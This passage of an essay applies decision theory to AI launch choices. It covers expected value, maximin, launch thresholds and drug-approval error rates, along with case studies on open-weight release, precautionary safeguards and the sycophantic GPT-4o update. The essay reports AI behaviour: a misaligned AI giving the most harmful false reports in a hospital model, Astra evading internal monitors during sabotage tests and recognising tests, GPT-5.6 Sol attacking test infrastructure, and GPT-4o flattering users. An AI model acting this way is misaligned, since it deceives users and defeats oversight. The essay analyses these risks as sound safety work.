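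This is a good reason to count losses fully, but it isn't by itself a reason to reject expected value. Suppose that a flawed full launch would destroy the company, whose future products would have been worth 500 to everyone affected. The loss is then 700 instead of 200, and the expected value of the full launch falls to −16. The staged launch now has the higher expected value, still 6.85, because the company would survive its smaller loss.

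The argument is stronger when the ruin would reach far beyond the company. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* separates ruin such as extinction from risks that stay local. Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly argues that a method that depends on the law of large numbers suits catastrophes badly because they are singular events. But choosing by expected value is also very cautious in such cases. If a flaw in a fully launched model could do $10 trillion of damage, the full launch would be worth less than a hold unless p was below about 2 in a million, and no test of a new model could support a figure that low. The two approaches then lead to the same decision, and any disagreement is likely to be about whether the catastrophe is possible at all.

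Another argument for worst-case rules is that the probabilities may be indefensible. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating an uncertain decision as if it were a bet in a casino, which gives people an illusion of control. This is a fair criticism of a company that treats its 5% estimate as a known probability. However, it doesn't justify maximin, which would make the company discard its whole range of probabilities along with the central estimate. The company could keep the range by using maxmin expected value.

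The decision then depends heavily on the upper limit of the range. The company stages the launch if that limit is below about 35% and holds if it is above, so an executive who wants a hold only has to argue for a wider range. Evidence can limit which ranges are defensible. If sound agents always pass the tests, a clean run can only lower the probability of a flaw. A critic who defends an upper limit of 40% after a clean run therefore has to maintain that a serious flaw was at least 40% likely before testing, which is twice the figure the company took from the record of earlier models.

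In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on Rawls, tried to set out when maximin is reasonable. His conditions are that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, that the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and that the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic. Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you knew nothing about the odds, you would be wise to choose the second.

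The invented agent does not meet these conditions. The range for p is rough but usable, the people who would benefit from a launch care about the $20 million, and the staged launch risks a loss that they could accept. A model that might help somebody cause mass deaths comes much closer to meeting them. The outcome is unacceptable and the probability is very hard to estimate, so the remaining dispute is about whether people care little about the benefits of release. The Encyclopedia describes Aldred's interpretation, on which this condition is met if some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so maximin can apply even when the benefits are enormous. Somebody who thinks that such a model would save many lives may well reject this interpretation, since withholding the model would then also lead to deaths.

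Gardiner's principle also requires that the outcomes considered be realistic. Without this requirement, anyone could invent a story in which holding back a model leads to catastrophe, such as a plague that only that model could have stopped, and maximin would give no guidance. But Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, at least roughly. Applying Gardiner's principle therefore requires some of the knowledge about probabilities that it was meant to do without. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that the principle captures our intuitions about precaution even in the central cases. It instead proposes several precautionary practices drawn from navigation that can't be ranked on a common scale of strength.

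In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends attention to the worst case. Buchak distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are precise, and argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

In Buchak's wider theory, the decision-maker starts from an option's worst payoff and adds the possible improvement multiplied by its risk-adjusted probability. One simple adjustment is to square the probability. At p = 5%, the full launch then scores −200 + 0.95² × 220 = −1.5, and the staged launch scores −15 + 0.95² × 23 = 5.8. A company that adjusts this way would choose the staged launch even if it knew for certain that p was 5%. A milder adjustment would favor the full launch. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity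 Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, also by Buchak, similarly concludes that either risk-avoidance or ambiguity aversion can give a donor good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

### Weighing outcomes without probabilities

Sunstein applies these ideas to AI. Nobody seems to have a basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years. Yet Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually defend some bounds. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

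Sunstein proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions even when they cannot estimate probabilities. In one of his examples, a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would lead to a ban, but if a $10 million loss is minor, the size of the possible gain is a good reason to allow the technology.

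For the invented company, moving from a full launch to a staged one improves the worst case by 185 and lowers the best case by 12. That trade is worthwhile on almost any view, even for someone who refuses to estimate p. Moving from a staged launch to a hold improves the worst case by 15 and lowers the best case by 8, and comparing those two numbers does little to settle the choice.

The range for p can be enough to rule out holding. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, in which officials check whether one option is better throughout the range they can defend. If a technology costs $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, they can reject a ban without a more precise estimate. Similarly, the staged launch has an expected value of 7.54 at p = 2% and 4.55 at p = 15%, so it beats holding throughout the company's range. The company needs a special rule for ambiguity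 only to choose between a staged launch and a full one, because the ranking of those two changes at about p = 6%.

Sunstein also considers a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other very bad hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on one or two of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for harms that will almost certainly happen. Any developer with a limited safety budget faces the same problem. It could devote its whole safety team to one extreme scenario while customers lose data to ordinary bugs.

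Even so, Sunstein is fairly sympathetic to precaution. When a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, and accepts that people will sometimes take too many. Sunstein does not derive this view from decision theory, and doubts that decision theory can settle the hardest cases.

### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

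In the payoff table, a flaw is a kind of accident. But a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims that conflict with its users' aims, may choose the most harmful action available and hide what it has done. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses how much a decision-maker should rely on an AI when nobody can tell whether it is aligned.

The main example is a hospital that gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each patient it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient it leaves untreated. The hospital knows that 40% of its patients need the treatment but not which ones. It can give an AI further facts about the patients, and the AI reports how those facts relate to need. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one gives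 the most harmful report consistent with the known 40%.

Fudenberg and Liang work out the best-case and worst-case payoffs per patient for each set of facts that the hospital might share. The efficient frontier consists of the pairs of payoffs in which the hospital cannot raise one without lowering the other. In this example the frontier has three corners.

| Point | What the hospital shares | Worst case | Best case |
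|---|---|---:|---:|
| Distrust | Nothing useful | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | A fact that singles out just under 20% of patients | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trust | A fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At the trust point, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment in both the best and worst cases. In the best case, the AI reports this. In the worst case, it reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The hospital knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and the false report is consistent with this because two-thirds of the 60% in the larger group is 40%. The hospital therefore treats the larger group, and none of those patients benefit. At the hedge point, the AI cannot mislead the hospital this way, because the hospital already knows that too few patients need treatment for the larger group,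 which is 80% of patients, to qualify.

The best point for the hospital depends on its Hurwicz weight on the worst case. In this example, it should trust the AI if the weight is below one-third, hedge if it is between one-third and one-half, and share nothing if it is higher. Fudenberg and Liang note that the hospital could interpret the weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. This interpretation makes the calculation pessimistic, because the worst case also assumes that the facts about the patients are those that let a misaligned AI do the most harm.

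In the June 2026 revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang let the hospital fix how many patients it treats, so that the AI only selects which ones. With 40% of patients in need, this improves the worst case of full reliance from −0.6 to −0.4. The points on the frontier are now distrust, partial reliance (using the AI for only some groups of patients) and full reliance. As the hospital grows more cautious, it should first stop using the AI for groups in which nearly everyone or hardly anyone benefits from treatment. It should continue longest for groups in which about half the patients benefit, because the AI's information can add the most there relative to the harm it could do.

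The hospital can improve the trade-off between the best and worst cases by restricting the AI's information, but not by limiting the number of treatments alone. If the AI's information is unrestricted, each unit of gain in the best case adds a unit of loss in the worst case, however low the limit. In one example, four-ninths of patients would benefit, and the hospital puts a weight of five-eighths on the worst case. With unrestricted information, it should not use the AI. But if it shares only facts that cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit, and treats one-sixth of its patients, the best case is a gain of 1/6 and the worst a loss of 1/18, which gives a weighted score of 1/36. The restriction still lets an aligned AI find patients who will certainly benefit, but prevents a misaligned one from selecting only patients who won't.

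The invented company's staged launch reaches a tenth of the customers. If that were the only difference from a full launch, the gain and loss would also be a tenth as large, +2 and −20. The expected value at p = 15% would then be −1.3, and the company would hold under maxmin expected value. The actual figures of +8 and −15 are better because they assume that the company monitors more closely and chooses early customers who have more to gain than most. A company that opens its product to a random 10% of users should not expect the same improvement.

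In the model, the AI is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and it makes a single decision, so the hospital cannot learn from experience and stop relying on it. These simplifications probably make reliance look worse than it would be with a slightly misaligned AI under close monitoring. They are more reasonable for a system that could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

### Estimating the worst case before publishing weights

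A developer that publishes a model's weights can neither stage the release nor undo it. If the invented company had to choose between a full launch and a hold, the launch would still have the higher expected value, at 9 against 0. Maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected value over the 2% to 15% range would all lead to a hold. These cautious rules gave different results earlier because a staged launch was available. Without that option, the decision depends much more on how bad the worst case is.

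OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025 with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Attackers could retrain the models, so testing them only as released would have missed much of the risk. Before publishing the weights, the company therefore tried to make the larger model as harmful as a capable attacker could, and assessed that version too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

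OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to its High danger level, the one below Critical, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with other open models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the first set of tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. In most of the biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to matching the altered model, and OpenAI published the weights.

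In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues found that the altered model performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, though it might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open models. They wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The 2026 conference version (Wallace et al., 2026) concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

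OpenAI estimated the worst case for one important kind of misuse and compared it with a limit. It then considered how much worse that case was than the situation without a release, because withholding a model prevents little of the harm if attackers can already download a similar one. This approach differs from maximin, which would have required OpenAI to withhold the model if any conceivable outcome of release was worse than every outcome of withholding it.

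This reasoning has a weakness when many developers use it. If each one compares its model with the best open model available, a long series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. A fixed limit prevents this if the developer enforces it and outsiders can check where it is set.

Outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's worst-case tests. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind them and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold, so a result below o3 is reassuring, but nobody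 outside the company can tell how much room for error it leaves without knowing the threshold.

METR's review did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a company that retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. Every worst-case estimate has to assume some limit on the attacker's money and skill. If the weights will circulate for years, that assumption also has to hold for future attackers, who will probably have better tools.

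## Deciding which error to prefer

Under any launch rule, an organisation will release some flawed systems and hold back some sound ones. If it tightens the rule, it will release fewer flawed systems but hold back more sound ones. It therefore has to decide how many sound systems it would hold back to avoid releasing one flawed system, and that depends on how much worse it is to release a flawed system than to hold back a sound one.

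### The launch threshold

Suppose for now that the organisation can only launch fully or hold. Let B be the gain from launching a sound system and H the loss from launching a flawed one, both relative to holding. The expected value of launching is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is positive when

p < B / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. The invented company's threshold is 20/220, or 9.1%. The company would launch at its working estimate of 5% and hold off at 15%, the top of its range.

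The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, H/B. A wrong launch costs the company $200 million and a wrong hold costs it $20 million, so the ratio is 10 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%. The threshold would be 50% at a ratio of 1 and about 1% at a ratio of 100. When the ratio is large, doubling the estimated loss roughly halves the acceptable failure probability, so errors in the loss estimate matter about as much as errors in p. If the company used its typical loss of $130 million instead of the $200 million average, its threshold would rise to 13.3%.

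Doctors use the same formula. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer developed it to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If we replace treatment with launching and disease with soundness, the company should launch when the agent is more than 1/(1 + 20/200), or 90.9%, likely to be sound, which means p must be below 9.1%.

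How sure doctors need to be before treating a disease varies a great deal with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

When the company can also stage the launch, it applies the formula to each step up in exposure.

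| Step | Extra gain if sound | Extra loss if flawed | Take the step if p is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From hold to staged launch | 8 | 15 | 8/23 = 34.8% |
| From staged to full launch | 12 | 185 | 12/197 = 6.1% |

The company should launch fully if p is below 6.1%, stage the launch between 6.1% and 34.8%, and hold above that. The 9.1% threshold no longer affects the decision. At that value of p, a full launch and a hold are worth the same, but a staged launch is worth 5.9 more than either.

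### False alarms, misses and the burden of proof

A safety test gives a false positive when it reports a flaw in a sound system, and a false negative when it misses a flaw. If the organisation acts on the result, a false positive leads to a wrong hold and a false negative leads to a wrong launch.

In drug trials the two errors have the opposite effects, because a trial looks for a benefit rather than a harm. A false positive (Type I error) leads the regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work, and a false negative (Type II error) leads it to reject one that does. Someone who applies a medical rule like "keep false positives below 5%" to AI safety testing will limit wrong holds, when the original rule limited wrong approvals.

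The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If a company launches unless someone shows a serious flaw, a team can get its product out by testing less. If the company waits until someone shows that the system is sound, the team has a reason to test thoroughly, but it can never finish because no number of clean tests can rule out a rare flaw. The company therefore has to specify how confident it must be before launching.

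Criminal courts have a similar problem. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt. If the invented company can only launch fully or hold, it needs the same confidence in its agent to launch.

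The cost ratio should also determine how hard a test is to pass. The estimates of p so far have assumed that sound agents always pass, but a demanding test will fail some of them too. Let a be the share of sound agents that fail the test and b the share of flawed agents that pass it. If the chance of a flaw before testing is 20%, and the company launches fully after a pass and holds after a fail, its expected cost from errors is

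0.8 × a × B + 0.2 × b × H

The table gives this cost in millions of dollars for four invented pass marks, with B at 20 and three values of H.

| Pass mark | Sound agents that fail | Flawed agents that pass | Cost if H = 40 | Cost if H = 200 | Cost if H = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 1% | 40% | 3.4 | 16.2 | 80.2 |
| Moderate | 10% | 15% | 2.8 | 7.6 | 31.6 |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 5.2 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
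| Very strict | 60% | 1% | 9.7 | 10.0 | 11.6 |

The moderate pass mark is best when a wrong launch is twice as bad as a wrong hold, the strict one when it is ten times as bad, and the very strict one when it is 50 times as bad. Given its payoffs, the company should accept a test that fails 30% of sound agents. With the lenient test, it should hold the launch whatever the result, because an agent that passed would still have a 9.2% chance of a serious flaw, just above the 9.1% threshold.

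The choice also depends on the developer's record. If only 5% of its earlier agents had been flawed, the moderate pass mark would be better than the strict one even with H at 200, because more of the agents that failed the strict test would be sound.

### How strict drug approval should be

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally used much the same standard to approve drugs for every disease. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of a positive result if the drug doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this limit should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

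In their model, a trial gives the drug to one group of patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to another group of the same size. The drug either has a modest benefit, equal to one-eighth of the standard deviation in patients' responses, or has harmful side effects and no benefit. The two possibilities are equally likely. The regulator approves the drug if the trial's test statistic exceeds a critical value.

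If the regulator approves an ineffective drug, everyone with the disease suffers the side effects. If it rejects an effective one, they all continue to suffer from the disease. The trial also exposes some patients to a drug that may only harm them, and if the drug works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else.

Montazerhodjat and Lo measured these harms with American data on death and disability from 2010. They defined a disease's severity as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gave 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment.

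They then chose the trial size and the critical value together to minimise the expected cost. The best critical value is

d/2 − ln(R)/d

where d is the average test statistic when the drug works, and R is how many times worse it is to reject an effective drug than to approve an ineffective one. If the two errors are equally bad, ln(R) is zero and the critical value lies halfway between the average results for a useless drug and an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, R is 0.71/0.07, or about 10, and the best trial size makes d about 2.8. The critical value falls from the halfway point of 1.4 to about 0.6, compared with 1.96 under the 2.5% convention.

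| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per group | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

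The convention is therefore far too strict for the deadliest diseases in the table and somewhat too lax for the mildest. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The general conclusion that strictness should depend on the stakes is hard to dispute, but the individual figures are less certain. The model uses a disease's whole severity as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, which amounts to assuming that the drug would remove the whole burden, and few drugs do. If a new drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would be about equally harmful, and the model's formulas would give a best rate of about 3.5%, close to the convention.

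The result is also sensitive to the prior probability that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that if pancreatic cancer drugs had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best rate of approving ineffective drugs would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also assumes that side effects do the same harm for every disease, although chemotherapy is much harder on patients than most medicines.

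The model may also understate the harm from caution. A commentary from FEE, a free-market advocacy group, points out that the model treats the supply of new drugs as fixed. Larger trials cost more, so companies may develop fewer drugs.

The FDA has since become more flexible about the 2.5% figure. Its January 2026 draft guidance lets a company define success as a high enough probability that the drug's effect exceeds some meaningful size. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the company need not tie that probability to the conventional error rate if the FDA agrees. The company still has to simulate in advance how often the trial would lead to the right decision.

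An AI developer that used the same pass mark for a spelling checker and an agent with access to customers' bank accounts would hold back too many harmless products and launch too many dangerous ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute the same mistake to the FDA.

### Treating a model as dangerous before the evidence is in

The threshold formula settles the decision only if the organisation knows whether p is above or below the threshold. When the defensible range for p extends to both sides of the threshold, the organisation can default to the safer error, which is the one it has chosen to risk when the evidence is inconclusive.

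In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They are meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. But its policy requires stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the capability threshold, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants the weaker ones. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3.

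Anthropic chose to risk giving Opus 4 protections it didn't need. Filters that screen requests and answers take extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and the company also put in place more than 100 security controls. But it gained practice in running the protections before they were certain to be necessary. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

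OpenAI took a similar approach in biology that summer. It rates a model High in biology and chemistry if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* reports no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, could do this, but OpenAI treated the agent as High. In August, OpenAI did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without thorough safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that the danger was real.

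A year later OpenAI applied the same principle to hacking. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before, with only a few days of preliminary results. Without waiting for confirmation, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. In this case later tests confirmed the suspicion.

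OpenAI also uses a default on a much smaller scale. If its monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Wrongly pausing one training run does little harm compared with an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, so this default seems easy to justify.

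The threshold formula explains why a developer should add safeguards on much weaker evidence than it would need to cancel a launch. Suppose a set of safeguards for a model would cost $3 million in computing power and blocked work, and would prevent $120 million of harm if the model had a dangerous ability. The safeguards are worth having if the probability of that ability is above 3/120, or 2.5%. Holding the model back would cost far more than $3 million, so the probability would have to be much higher to justify it.

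For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra, the precautionary default determined how the company classified the model and which safeguards it added before releasing it. The word "precautionary" can therefore mislead outsiders. Once the safeguards are in place, the launch decision depends on whether they are good enough, and a developer that classified the model cautiously may not be as cautious in judging the safeguards.

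For Astra, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to stop them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. These tests were deliberately hostile, and no single layer has to catch everything. But if a developer assumes the worst about a model's abilities because the evidence is unclear, it is reasonable to ask it to make a similar assumption about the safeguards.

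Publishing weights removes this middle course, so a precautionary High classification for an open-weight model would probably mean not releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes the evidence for a flaw is a few experienced people saying that something feels wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI had this kind of evidence about an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and launched the update anyway. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

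The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

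Before the launch, the standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression. It had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable results, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

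The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Employees gave journalists a less flattering account. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, users of the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, but the team responsible for the chatbot's tone said the new version was too eager to keep the conversation going. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the same investigation, says OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed users returning.

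The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the flaw, and OpenAI's main failure was in how it weighed their warning.

The A/B test deserved little weight as evidence against sycophancy. A sycophantic model pleases people in a short trial, so a good result was at least as likely with the flaw as without it. The testers' doubts were stronger evidence. Suppose testers object to 60% of flawed updates and 15% of sound ones, and 10% of updates are flawed. Their objection then raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 31%. At 31%, launching makes sense only if a wrong launch is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong hold. Holding an update for a few weeks to investigate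 a complaint would have harmed users little, so it is hard to believe the ratio was that low.

OpenAI then said that its safety review would formally treat deception, reliability, personality and similar matters as reasons to block a launch. Until then, its blocking safety tests had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and it had used its measures of problems like deception and made-up facts more to track progress. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers before some launches.

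The new tests seem to have helped. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But these figures concern a flaw OpenAI already knew about. The commitment to act on testers' impressions matters most for flaws that nobody has measured yet, and it is harder for outsiders to check.

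If testers learn that any complaint stops a launch, they may complain too often or, under pressure from colleagues, too rarely. The company should record their complaints and how often these turn out to be right, so that it can replace the invented 60% and 15% with real figures.

### When holding is not the safer choice

An organisation that holds a launch when in doubt avoids the harm the launch itself would cause, but it can also harm people the system would have helped. A patient who dies while regulators reject or delay a drug that works is as badly off as one who dies of side effects. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the delay from testing an effective pancreatic cancer drug on 1,027 patients per group causes about 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug would.

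When an AI system that finds security flaws is withheld, the people who go without it are mainly network defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests suggesting that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This supports the company's argument that defenders have a brief advantage, which they would lose if the launch were delayed. The argument is weaker for Astra, which can exploit the flaws it finds. But OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities still exclude most of the organisations that attackers might target.

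Safeguards have the same drawback to a lesser degree. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did, but they also hinder some honest users, who can retry their requests on a less capable model. Astra's checks can interrupt even work with no apparent connection to security, such as long-running agent tasks, and OpenAI expected them to disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately intended.

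A hold also leaves customers with whatever they were using before, which may be worse. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. If Astra behaves equally well in real use, holding it back would keep customers on an agent more likely to exceed its instructions. That is far from certain, because Astra often recognises tests. One rare failure by a better hacker could also do more damage than many by a weaker one. An organisation should still compare a new system with the one it would replace, and count any reduction in harm as part of B.

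Holding back a release also does not remove the risk from internal use. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under tighter controls while it delayed the release. The company has said that before the summer of 2026, its monitoring did not cover every internal use of models with tools.

Finally, holding a launch makes sense as a tie-breaker but has major drawbacks as a general policy. No test can completely rule out a serious flaw, so a company that holds whenever it can't rule one out is in practice following maximin and will never launch anything.

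Suppose the invented company had to decide whether to launch each of 100 agents, all with the same payoffs. The table shows how much each policy would lose, in millions of dollars, compared with making the choice that turned out best for each agent.

| Policy | 5 of 100 agents flawed | 15 of 100 agents flawed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always launch fully | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Always stage the launch | 1,215 | 1,245 |
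| Always hold | 1,900 | 1,700 |

If 5 of the 100 agents are flawed, a company that always holds avoids 5 wrong launches but makes 95 wrong holds, and it loses almost twice as much as if it had launched everything. If 15 are flawed, always holding loses less than launching fully but more than staging. Always holding would lose the least of the three policies only if at least 35 agents were flawed.

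## Staging a launch or waiting for more evidence

A company that always launches, always stages or always holds treats every agent alike. It can usually do better by learning more about each one, either by testing it for longer or by releasing it to a few customers and watching what happens. Both take time, so the company has to judge whether the information is worth the wait.

### What a test is worth

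Suppose the invented company can run one more test before it launches. The test catches 80% of flawed agents and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. With p at 5%, the chance of an alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%. Bayes' rule then gives a new p for each test result, and the payoff table gives each option's value in millions of dollars.

| Result | Chance | New value of p | Full launch | Staged launch | Hold |
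|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 13.5% | 29.6% | −45.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Pass | 86.5% | 1.2% | 17.5 | 7.7 | 0 |

The company should stage the launch after an alarm and launch fully after a pass. The expected value of this plan is 0.135 × 1.2 + 0.865 × 17.5, or about 15.3, compared with 9 for a full launch without testing. The difference, about 6.3, is the value of the information and the most the company should pay for the test, including losses from delay. If the test costs $1 million and each week of delay loses another $1 million on average, the test is worth running only if it takes five weeks or less.

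The test's value of 6.3 is the average gain from staging flawed agents minus the average loss from staging sound ones. In 4% of cases, the test moves a flawed agent from a full launch to a staged one, for a gain of 185, or 7.4 averaged over all cases. In 9.5% of cases, it moves a sound agent to a staged launch, for a loss of 12, or 1.1 averaged over all cases. A perfect test would be worth 10.

A test that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. If the test caught only 30% of flawed agents and raised a false alarm on 25% of sound ones, an alarm would raise p to only 5.9%, just below the 6.1% at which a staged launch becomes better. The company would therefore launch fully whatever the result. For the same reason, information is worth most when the decision is close. The original test is worth 1.8 at p = 2% and almost 8 at p = 6%, but only about 4.8 at p = 15%, where the company would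 stage the launch even without the test.

The test can also lead two decision rules to the same choice. Before the test, expected value favours a full launch, but maxmin expected value favours a staged one because the range for p runs up to 15%. A pass lowers the top of the range to 3.8%, and both rules then favour a full launch.

All this depends on knowing the test's error rates. If flawed agents recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, it catches 40% of them instead of 80%, and the test's value drops from 6.3 to 2.6.

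### The option to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Development can't be undone, but a planner who preserves the area can still develop it later. If better information is coming, preservation therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out, even for a planner who isn't averse to risk.

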